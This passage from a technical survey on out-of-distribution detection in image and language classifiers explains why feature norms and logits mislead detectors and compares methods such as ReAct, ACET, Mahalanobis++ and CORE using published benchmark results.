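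*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves a similar bound for any training set, in a theory of infinitely wide networks. But a bounded output can still be large, and a confidence that can never reach 1 could be 0.999.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) expect outputs to diverge in regression networks with few input dimensions, no restriction on the output and no normalisation. They demonstrated this by training small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a ReLU network extends its last straight piece. Its slope is about 6 at x = 3, so it predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36.

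Whether the output keeps growing also depends on the activation function. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the output settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, levels off in only one direction, but Rocha and colleagues found growth on both sides in 14 of 15 trained GELU networks. Units with positive input weights drive the growth on one side, and units with negative weights drive it on the other.

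There are three proposed reasons why other networks settle on a constant: softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits the activations, and the output for distant inputs in high dimensions depends on little more than the biases. The softmax limit is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the logits can still diverge, and the probabilities may then settle on certainty in a single class. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation either, since Kang and colleagues saw activations shrink in networks without it. Bounded inputs and the poor match between unfamiliar features and the weights therefore better explain small norms on natural images.

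Other kinds of data, such as time, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem by Hein and colleagues to models that predict a patient's disease state at a future date. It reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution just a few years beyond the observed time points, so the limit may matter in practice for these models.

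### Units that respond too strongly

An ordinary photograph can produce a large output if a few units respond much more strongly than they do on training data. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, measured the average activation of every last-layer feature in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same for all features on ImageNet images, but varied widely on iNaturalist photographs of plants, with sharp peaks at some features. Images of scenes and textures also produced more unusually high averages than unusually low ones.

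ReAct limits these peaks by replacing each activation hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c). The limit c is the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, which was 1.00 for this network. Suppose a familiar image has features (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6) and an unfamiliar one has (0.1, 0.2, 3.5, 0.1). Their L1 norms are 3.0 and 3.9, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar when judged by its norm. Clipping at 1 leaves the first norm unchanged and reduces the second to 1.4.

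With the energy score, clipping cut the average FPR95 on four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image. It had an FPR95 of 56.5%, so ReAct improved on it by 25 percentage points. The choice of limit mattered:

| Share of ID activations below the limit | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.4% | 75.1% |
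| 99% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations produced half of the improvement, which is good evidence that a few extreme values cause much of the detection error. The system can avoid the accuracy loss by using the unclipped features to choose the label. On CIFAR-10, ReAct reduced the energy score's FPR95 only from 35.6% to 32.9%, so extreme activations seem to matter less there.

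Sun and colleagues trace the peaks partly to batch normalisation, which Yu and colleagues also blamed for large activations on unfamiliar images. For an activation z, it computes

γ · (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where the mean and standard deviation come from the training data, and γ and β are learned constants. If a unit's training mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.1, an activation of 2 on an unfamiliar image becomes 10 before the last two constants apply.

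To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues recomputed the means and standard deviations on a batch of OOD images. The peaks disappeared, and the energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct. The disappearance of the peaks is better evidence for the explanation than the AUROC, which overstates the case because the experimenter must already know which images are OOD to treat them differently.

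Even so, batch normalisation can't be the only cause. Networks with group or weight normalisation, neither of which relies on stored averages of activations, showed similarly uneven responses. Clipping also lowered their FPR95, by 14.7 and 23.5 points respectively.

Sun and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping lowers the logits more for OOD inputs if each class's weights have a positive sum. One can always ensure this by adding a constant a to every weight, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged. But this also adds a‖h‖₁, a multiple of the feature norm, to every logit and therefore to the energy score. Their experiments did not require positive sums, but imposing them improved detection, which suggests that the clipped norm is itself informative.

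### Features shared with known classes

Large outputs do not require any abnormal activation. A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes, and an unfamiliar object may have those features too. Suppose a network that distinguishes cars from boats computes its car logit as

4 × wheels − 4 × hull + 0.05 × handle

A car with a wheel activation of 2 gets a logit of 8. A pram with the same wheel activation and a handle activation of 3 gets 8.15. The handle is the best clue that the pram is not a car, but it changes the logit by only 0.15 because handles were little help in telling cars from boats during training.

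In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that, in trained networks generally, small weights help to separate the known classes but discard information that could reveal an unknown one. They call this the "attenuation hypothesis". Their detector uses the features from both before and after multiplication by the weights, and they found that it needed both to achieve its improved results.

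A network may also fail to pick up a novel feature at all. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of truly new features. Its method misses fewer anomalies by looking for parts of an image that the familiar features do not explain.

If shared features cause large outputs, unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes should be the hardest to detect. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on clothing and 0.46 on smoothed noise. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) similarly found that characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, were harder to tell from digits than noise was. With CIFAR-10, it found that resized unfamiliar images were harder to detect than cropped ones, and suggests that cropping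 breaks up the overall structure the images share with familiar objects.

Inputs crafted to deceive a model are a further exception, since they too can produce large outputs.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two ways to lower confidence away from the training data. One of them, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise images. These images are made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. The loss for a noise image is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable.

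ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) searches near each noise image for one on which the network is more confident, and trains on that image instead. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 0.10 means complete uncertainty.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most confident image found near each noise image | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
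| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

CEDA lowered confidence on noise like that in its training data, but the network remained highly confident on some images close to that noise. ACET mostly fixed this. Neither method affected confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs share many features with the CIFAR-10 classes. Test error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET, so lowering confidence on noise did not reduce accuracy.

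With ACET, images must be scaled by a larger factor before the network becomes highly confident, but the problem remains because the network still consists of linear layers and ReLU units. On CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, the share with more than 95% confidence was 3.4%, down from 99.9%. For the house-number network, it was still 50.2%.

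### An extra class for distant inputs

Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs is not enough on its own, since the theorem applies to that class too and any class may win far from the data. PreLoad, the method that Rashid and colleagues developed, makes the extra class win by giving it the logit

w·h² + b

where h² is the feature vector with every entry squared and all the weights in w are positive. The other logits grow only in proportion to h. If a known class has the logit 5h for a single feature h, and the extra class has 0.1h², the known class leads by 50 to 10 at h = 10. At h = 100, the extra class leads by 1,000 to 500. A very large feature norm therefore counts as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, the reverse of its meaning in most norm-based scores.

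Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 outlier images. They tested it on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six sets of more realistic images, some of which were noise within the valid pixel range.

| FPR95 | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, realistic sets | CIFAR-100, realistic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
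| Extra class without squaring | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The 20% is an average over five training runs, and one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce its error margin of 20 points. Squaring the features removed the risk of such a failure but made little difference on the realistic datasets, where most of the benefit came from adding an extra class and training it on outliers.

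### A distribution over the last layer's weights

Bayesian methods can limit confidence far from the data without outliers in the training set. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on them, and average the predictions over that distribution. Far from the data, small differences in the weights produce very different logits, so the average prediction is less certain. For two classes, if the gap between the logits has mean m and variance v, the confidence is approximately

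1 / (1 + exp(−|m| / √(1 + πv/8)))

Multiplying the features by α multiplies m by α and v by α². The numerator and the square root then grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off below 1. The table uses the earlier example with logits x and 0, where x is now a feature with a weight of 1.

| x | Confidence, fixed weight | Confidence, weight with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
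| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The method works on an already trained network, and in the two-class case it doesn't change the predicted labels. Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on pairs of easily confused classes from four datasets. On noise multiplied by 100, average confidence fell from 98.8–100% to 50.6–67.5%. Confidence on familiar images fell too, from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to help choose the spread of the distribution, balancing low confidence on noise against high confidence on familiar data.

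Their theorem covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, putting a distribution over the last layer's weights lowered the average confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the confidence of an MNIST network stayed at 99.9%. The better of two methods that put a distribution over every layer's weights reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but its predictions took about 24 times as long as those of the last-layer method.

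A confidence that levels off below 1 can still be far too high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2021), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig add a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The square root in the formula then grows faster than m, so the confidence falls towards 1/k for k classes. Adding x³ to the variance in the example above lowers the confidence to 0.62 at x = 10 and 0.51 at x = 1,000. Neither Bayesian method changes the average logits, so neither improves a detector that measures their norm.

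## How the norm signal varies across models and tasks

Most of the results so far come from a few kinds of network, often ResNets trained on CIFAR or ImageNet. Across a wider range of models, the norm signal varies greatly in both strength and direction. The broadest evidence is in *Mahalanobis++*, for which Müller and Hein ran 16 post-hoc detectors on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers.

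### Forty-four ImageNet models

The models include ResNets, newer convolutional networks and transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%. Each detector was tested on five OOD datasets: wildlife from iNaturalist, textures, a varied set of photographs called OpenImage-O, and two sets that resemble the ImageNet classes more closely. One of these two, NINCO, contains no ImageNet objects. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five datasets. The last row refers to a change explained below.

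| Detector | Average over 44 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 27.0% | 72.0% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 24.3% | 75.8% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 22.6% | 95.9% |
| ASH | 90.7% | 40.6% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 19.7% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features scaled to unit length | 34.9% | 17.7% | 52.5% |

Energy did best on a large pretrained transformer, EVA-02, and worst on a ResNet-50 trained with a recent recipe, where its average AUROC was 0.526, barely above chance. A second ResNet-50 in the study was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together. On that model, energy's FPR95 was 47.3%, and ASH had its best result of all 44 models. Mahalanobis distance did worse on the second ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 95.5%, compared with 49.5% on the first. A detector's results on ResNet-50 are therefore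 hard to interpret without knowing the training recipe.

Pretraining data also made a large difference. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-B had an energy FPR95 of 90.9% when trained on ImageNet alone and 40.1% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with roughly 21,000 classes. For SwinV2-B, a transformer, the figures were 66.2% and 35.5%. Some of this gain may come from prior exposure, because ImageNet-21k may contain some of the objects that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar.

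### Mahalanobis distance and its assumptions

To calculate Mahalanobis distance, a detector uses the training features to estimate a mean μ_c for every class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score of an input with feature vector h is

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A vector 2 units from the class mean along the first axis has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while a vector 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16.

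The formula models each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. In high dimensions, this implies that norms within a class are nearly constant. The squared norm averages ‖μ_c‖² plus the total variance of the features, and with about a thousand features, the individual deviations largely cancel out.

Müller and Hein tested these assumptions on a pretrained SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features. Vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians had nearly constant norms within each class, as expected, but the norms of the real training features varied much more, both within and between classes. The shape of the feature distribution also differed between classes. A measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared variance was 0.26 for this model, compared with 0.05 for a ViT-B/16 whose norms were nearly constant.

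As a result, the distance partly depended on the feature norm. Images with large norms tended to be far from every class mean, and images with small norms tended to be close to at least one, whether or not they came from ImageNet. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of the NINCO images by a constant and leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector caught every NINCO image when the constant was 2 and missed all of them when it was zero or about one half.

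A vector of zeros can pass as a familiar image because it deviates from the class mean in only one direction, along the line from the mean to the origin. A real image deviates in all 1,024 directions, and each adds about 1 on average to its squared distance from the mean, for a total of about 1,000. Even if the zero vector is 20 standard deviations from the mean, its squared distance is only 400, so it looks more typical than most real photographs.

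The same weakness appears with plain black images, which contain almost no variation and so tend to activate the network weakly and produce short feature vectors. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 sets of artificial images, including noise and single colours, and counted a failure whenever a detector accepted at least 10% of a set. Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of the sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a transformer pretrained on images and captions.

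### When discarding the norm helps

*Mahalanobis++* replaces every feature vector h with h/‖h‖, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new images. This improved the average FPR95 of 41 of the 44 models. On SwinV2-B, the share of NINCO images accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the failures on artificial images fell from ten to none. But a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet still had 15 failures, down from 16.

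Scaling the features also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. Both detectors rejected 5% of the ImageNet images, but with scaling the rejected images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

Two of the three models that got worse were transformers trained with "augreg", a combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms varied little and had no correlation with Mahalanobis distance, so scaling had no norm-related problem to correct. For the base-size model, scaling raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%. Another model, fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint with different settings, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet but had a much higher FPR95, at 54.2% before scaling and 38.2% after.

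Energy and the feature norm treat large outputs as familiar, whereas Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B treated small ones as familiar. Neither rule works for all unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein found that, in models with and without pretraining, NINCO photographs often had larger feature norms than ImageNet images, while noise images tended to have smaller ones. In SwinV2-B, however, many NINCO images had fairly small norms. Müller and Hein note that the usual claim that OOD images have smaller norms is based mostly on simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

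Removing the norm helps Mahalanobis distance because the direction of the features still separates many familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A detector that relies mostly on the norm would lose most of its information, as in the T2FNorm example, where normalising made a familiar and an unfamiliar vector identical.

Dividing a trained network's logits by their norm can fix a poor confidence estimate when the aim is to detect the network's mistakes. For example, the maximum logit is higher for (12, 11.9, 0) than for (5, 0, 0), even though the top two classes in the first vector are almost tied. After division, the largest entries are 0.71 and 1, so the clear prediction ranks higher. Unlike LogitNorm, this method needs no retraining and removes the norm from the confidence score at test time.

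Adding the same constant to every logit changes the result of dividing the logits by their Euclidean norm. For example, the logit vectors (12, 11, 10) and (2, 1, 0) give the same softmax probabilities, but their largest entries after division are 0.63 and 0.89. Subtracting each vector's mean before dividing removes this difference, because both vectors become (1, 0, −1).

### Keeping part of the norm

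Scaling to unit length is an all-or-nothing choice. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replace it with a family of rescalings:

h → h/‖h‖^β

The direction stays the same and the norm becomes ‖h‖^(1−β). The exponent β controls how much of the original variation in norms remains:

| β | New norm if the old norm is 4 | New norm if the old norm is 9 |
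|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 81 |
| 0 (no change) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 (unit length) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The order of the norms reverses above 1. The best exponent varied widely between models, and even between OOD datasets for the same detector. It was sometimes negative.

Janiak and colleagues choose β without OOD data by calculating the product of two properties of the rescaled ID features for values of β between −2 and 2. The first property is the local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the features occupy around a typical point. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from its largest direction to its smallest. They choose the β at which the product has its most pronounced peak or trough inside that range.

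Across 12 transformers and the same five OOD datasets, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% with features scaled to unit length and 35.3% with the chosen exponent. For one model pretrained on images and captions, the figures were 33.5%, 27.8% and 26.4%. For a ViT, scaling to unit length raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen exponent gave 35.8%. The chosen exponent improves on unit length by only 0.7 points on average, so its main benefit may be avoiding a bad choice of scaling.

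Across models, a lower product went with better detection, but within a model the selection rule often picks the exponent that gives the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not determine the best exponent for a given model. The main justification for the rule is therefore that it worked on the models they tested.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

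In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 17 detectors, including their own, on three ImageNet classifiers and two CIFAR-100 networks. They tested each classifier on eight OOD datasets. The table shows average AUROC on ImageNet.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| ASH | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
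| GradNorm | 0.817 | 0.518 | 0.393 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis distance, unit length | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| CORE | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

ASH and GradNorm did well on the convolutional network but fell to chance or below on at least one transformer. Energy was much steadier, so not every score that uses the size of the outputs fails this way. Yang and colleagues attribute ASH's failure to layer normalisation, which leaves transformer features without the many near-zero values that ASH relies on.

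Results varied even for the same score and architecture. Energy on Swin-B had an AUROC of 0.840 here but 0.62 in the *DAVIS* experiments described earlier. The two sets of experiments used different OOD data and may also have used different versions of the network.

The CORE score combines energy with a measure of direction that is separate from the norm. It splits the feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual perpendicular to that vector, then calculates the cosine between this residual and the class's average residual. Suppose the class's weight vector is (1, 0, 0) and its average residual points along (0, 1, 0). The feature vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have the same norm and the same logit for that class, but the cosine is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

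Combining the two scores helped on every network. Averaged over all five, energy alone had an AUROC of 0.806, the cosine alone 0.813 and their sum 0.849. Yang and colleagues argue that the two signals fail almost independently because the parts of the vector are at right angles, but this geometry does not guarantee independence. Energy also uses the logits of the other classes, which can depend on the residual, and the two scores had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the cases Yang and colleagues examined.

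Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar dependence on architecture when they compared 22 scores on the convolutional network VGG-13 and a fine-tuned ViT. They trained both on four datasets of small images and grouped the OOD data into near, middle and far. On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near-OOD data, but scores based on distances and class boundaries outperformed them as the shift grew. On the ViT, the best scores more often used residuals, as ViM does.

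They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new model from eight measures of neural collapse, the regular arrangement of features described earlier. A predictor trained on VGG-13 models shortlisted about eight of the 22 detectors for each ResNet-18 model. The best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22 by 55–80% less than the strongest fixed choice did.

Part of that gain comes from choosing the best of eight scores after seeing the results. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% for near and middle shifts and 65% for far ones. Random shortlists did about as well as the predictor on 47 ImageNet models. Measurements of the training features cannot yet replace a test on unfamiliar inputs.

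### Models trained on one kind of image

ImageNet contains animals, tools, buildings and food, but a medical classifier may be trained only on tissue slides from one type of microscope. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier trained on such narrow data may fail to detect that a photograph of a car is out-of-distribution. In experiments on eight such datasets, FPR95 could exceed 50% even for extreme shifts.

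They argue that training on the labels does not lead the network to represent what all its images have in common. If every slide has the same staining and texture, these properties don't help distinguish one tissue from another, so the network discards them and keeps only the directions that separate its classes. A car then looks unfamiliar to the network only if it differs from the slides along those directions.

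For example, suppose a classifier has two features. The first separates two tissue types, and the second responds to anything that is not a slide, but training has shrunk the second feature's responses by a factor of 100. A slide with features (3, 0) is unaffected, but a car that would have had features (3, 5) now has (3, 0.05), so their norms differ by less than 0.02%.

Yang and colleagues measured this loss with the effective rank, which counts roughly how many directions share the variance of the features. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the ResNet-50 had 2,048 features. The other two datasets, pictures of rocks and of household waste, had more variety within each class, and their features kept more directions.

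They also derive an upper limit on how much the distributions of energy and softmax confidence can differ between ID and OOD inputs. The limit is small when OOD inputs resemble ID inputs along the class directions and little of either lies outside those directions. The first condition assumes much of what the theory is meant to explain. Some signal also seems to survive, since OOD features had more energy outside the class directions in 28 of 30 tests on the six severe cases.

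Harun and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks with stronger neural collapse were better at OOD detection. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. When the classes differ in many visual properties, the directions that separate them can also reveal an unfamiliar scene.

To restore the missing directions, Yang and colleagues train the classifier to reproduce part of the features of DINOv2, a model pretrained on many kinds of image. They first remove the directions in DINOv2's features that separate the classes. For ResNet-50, this training lowered the average FPR95 on images from other domains by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points for nearest-neighbour distance.

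DINOv2's features alone could not replace the classifier. Their FPR95 was 1.09% on images from other domains but 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on one domain gradually brought the original problem back, so starting from a broadly trained model does not guarantee avoiding it.

### When a large logit means something else

Energy and similar scores rely on the assumption that large logits are evidence for a familiar class. In *CURE-OOD* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues tested these scores on models that use CT scans to predict how long cancer patients will live or remain free of a recurrence. They trained 16 models, one for each combination of four outcomes and four scanner settings. The OOD scans for each model came from the same collection but had a different setting, such as slices 2.5 mm thick instead of 2 mm.

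| AUROC, averaged over the four outcomes | Energy | ASH |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Exposure time | 0.381 | 0.382 |
| Slice thickness | 0.459 | 0.467 |
| X-ray tube current | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Every value is below 0.5, so both scores had a modest tendency to rank the shifted scans as more familiar than the ID scans. Each test used only 100 ID and 100 OOD scans, so an uninformative score could easily differ from 0.5 by 0.04. The slice thickness results could be due to chance, but the exposure time results are harder to explain that way.

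The structure of the model suggests why the ranking might reverse. It divides time into m intervals, eight in these experiments, and calculates

f_k = Σ (θᵢ · h + bᵢ), summing over i from k + 1 to m

for k = 0, 1, …, m. Here θᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and biases. Each f_k is the logit for an event, such as death or a recurrence, in one particular period, and f_m is the logit for no event by the final time point. The sum for f_m has no terms, so f_m is always 0. The softmax probability of no event is therefore 1/Σₖ exp(f_k), and taking logarithms gives

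energy score = −log(probability of no event)

If energy is calculated from all the logits, it measures how poor a patient's prognosis is, not how familiar the scan is. Training gives patients with a good prognosis strongly negative values of f_k for every k below m. A patient with a 95% chance of no event has an energy score of 0.05, and one with a 40% chance has a score of 0.92. If many familiar patients have a good prognosis and unfamiliar scans make the prediction less favourable, energy will rank the scans backwards.

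Zhao and colleagues propose a score based on the hazard, the probability that a patient who has not yet had an event will have one in a given interval. They subtract the average training hazard from the patient's predicted hazard in each interval, add up the differences, and treat a large total as a sign of an unfamiliar scan. The differences keep their signs, so a patient with an unusually low hazard gets a low total and looks very familiar. A large total could also mean that the patient is seriously ill, and the score alone cannot distinguish serious illness from a change in the scanner.

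### What to check before trusting a small norm

Using small norms as a warning requires testing the exact trained model, since published results for its architecture may not apply. Fine-tuning can change the norms even when accuracy barely changes, so the test needs repeating after each update. Comparing the norms of in-distribution inputs class by class also helps. If one class naturally has small norms, a single threshold will reject its inputs far more often than those of other classes.

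Checking the direction of the score requires OOD examples of several kinds, which should include unseen objects similar to the training classes, inputs from other domains, and blank or noisy inputs. An AUROC well below 0.5 on one kind shows that the score ranks that kind backwards. Reversing the score is safe only if it ranks every kind backwards. If a model gives unfamiliar photographs large norms and blank images small ones, reversing the score would catch more of the photographs but miss the blank images.

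To test whether the norm adds anything, one can run a detector that ignores it, such as Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features, on the same examples. For a model that isn't a classifier, the first step is to work out what a large output means. In the survival models, it could simply mean a high risk of death.

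## Whether classifier outputs can identify out-of-distribution inputs

Every detector described so far relies on the assumption that a classifier's features or logits show whether an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues think this assumption is wrong, and that a better score cannot fix the problem because it lies in what the classifier learns.

### The misspecification argument

The argument has four steps:

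1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart.
2. The network therefore has no reason to learn or keep features that would distinguish those classes from everything else.
3. Its logits measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and distances between its features measure how unusual its internal representation of an input is.
4. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, so some detection errors are unavoidable.

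The first step holds for ordinary cross-entropy training, which uses no unfamiliar inputs. The second step is weaker, because a network may keep features that training does not require. Only experiments can show how much useful information survives. The third step applies best to softmax confidence. Energy and the norms also depend on the overall size of the outputs, which may carry a separate signal.

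The fourth step would hold even for a perfect model of the training data. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A value of −3 is rare among the familiar data, but about 3,000 times rarer among the unfamiliar data. If the two sources are equally common, the value is almost certainly familiar, yet a detector that flags rare values would flag it. If the unfamiliar data were centred on −2 instead, flagging −3 would be the right decision. The best score depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, so this part of the objection applies to any detector built without that knowledge, whether or not it uses a classifier.

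### Ambiguous familiar images and confident errors

Logit-based scores can fail in two opposite ways. The first is to make familiar images look unfamiliar when they have more than one reasonable label, such as a photograph of a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images in ImageNet and compared them with images from 637 classes outside the usual 1,000, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) had assembled in *ImageNet-OOD*. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, because the networks' uncertain outputs for the ambiguous photographs led to scores like those of unfamiliar images.

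In the second kind of failure, the classifier confidently labels an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

They also tested 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist photographs. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes). Two of the models show how much the results varied:

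| FPR95 | Softmax confidence, ImageNet-OOD | Maximum logit, ImageNet-OOD | Softmax confidence, textures | Maximum logit, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 pretraining | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The large pretrained transformer did much better, but at this threshold it still accepted nearly half of the ImageNet-OOD images on its better score.

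A language test gave similar results. It used a BART model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on in-distribution pairs. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, four logit-based scores had an FPR95 of 95–96%, about the same as an uninformative score. On QNLI, adapted from a question-answering dataset, the paper's text gives an FPR95 above 92%, but its table shows 83–88%. The high FPR95 on SNLI is less of a concern because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and the model may classify many of its pairs correctly. Accepting QNLI pairs is more clearly a mistake, since QNLI is a different task.

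### Overlapping features and the oracle

Using the features instead of the logits doesn't help if out-of-distribution inputs have features that overlap with those of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. Dogs produced nearly the same features as cats, since the network's training hadn't required it to distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

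To estimate how much of this error any detector could avoid, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ImageNet features from OOD features using examples of both, an advantage ordinary detectors lack. They tested the oracle on held-out images and called the gap between its AUROC and 1 the irreducible error, the part that no feature-based method could remove.

They also identified a second source of error, irrelevant features. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that improved detection of one OOD set could worsen detection of another. In a small transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist photographs.

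Both errors fell slowly as models got larger. With features from ViT-G/14, the oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. On each of twelve models, all six ordinary detectors scored below the oracle.

### Is the error irreducible?

The oracle doesn't establish the limit that Li and colleagues claim, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that another function of the same features would detect. Suppose a network has one feature, equal to −1 for one known class, 1 for the other and 0 for every unfamiliar input. A linear score can only rise or fall from −1 to 1, so it places unfamiliar inputs between the two known classes and its AUROC is 0.5. The feature's absolute value separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. The Euclidean feature norm and Mahalanobis distance are scores of this kind.

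The unavoidable error could therefore be much smaller than the oracle's error. Still, no score computed from the features can separate two inputs whose features are identical, though the oracle experiments don't measure how often that happens. They do show that ordinary detectors perform much worse than a simple classifier that has seen the OOD data, and this finding holds even though the oracle is linear.

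There is good evidence that the training labels affect what a network can detect. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include sea lions but not fur seals. Using Mahalanobis distance, it accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals as familiar. A classifier with the same kind of architecture, trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of the photographs correctly and mistook 6% for sea lions. The photographs therefore contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, but the first network's training labels didn't require it to do so.

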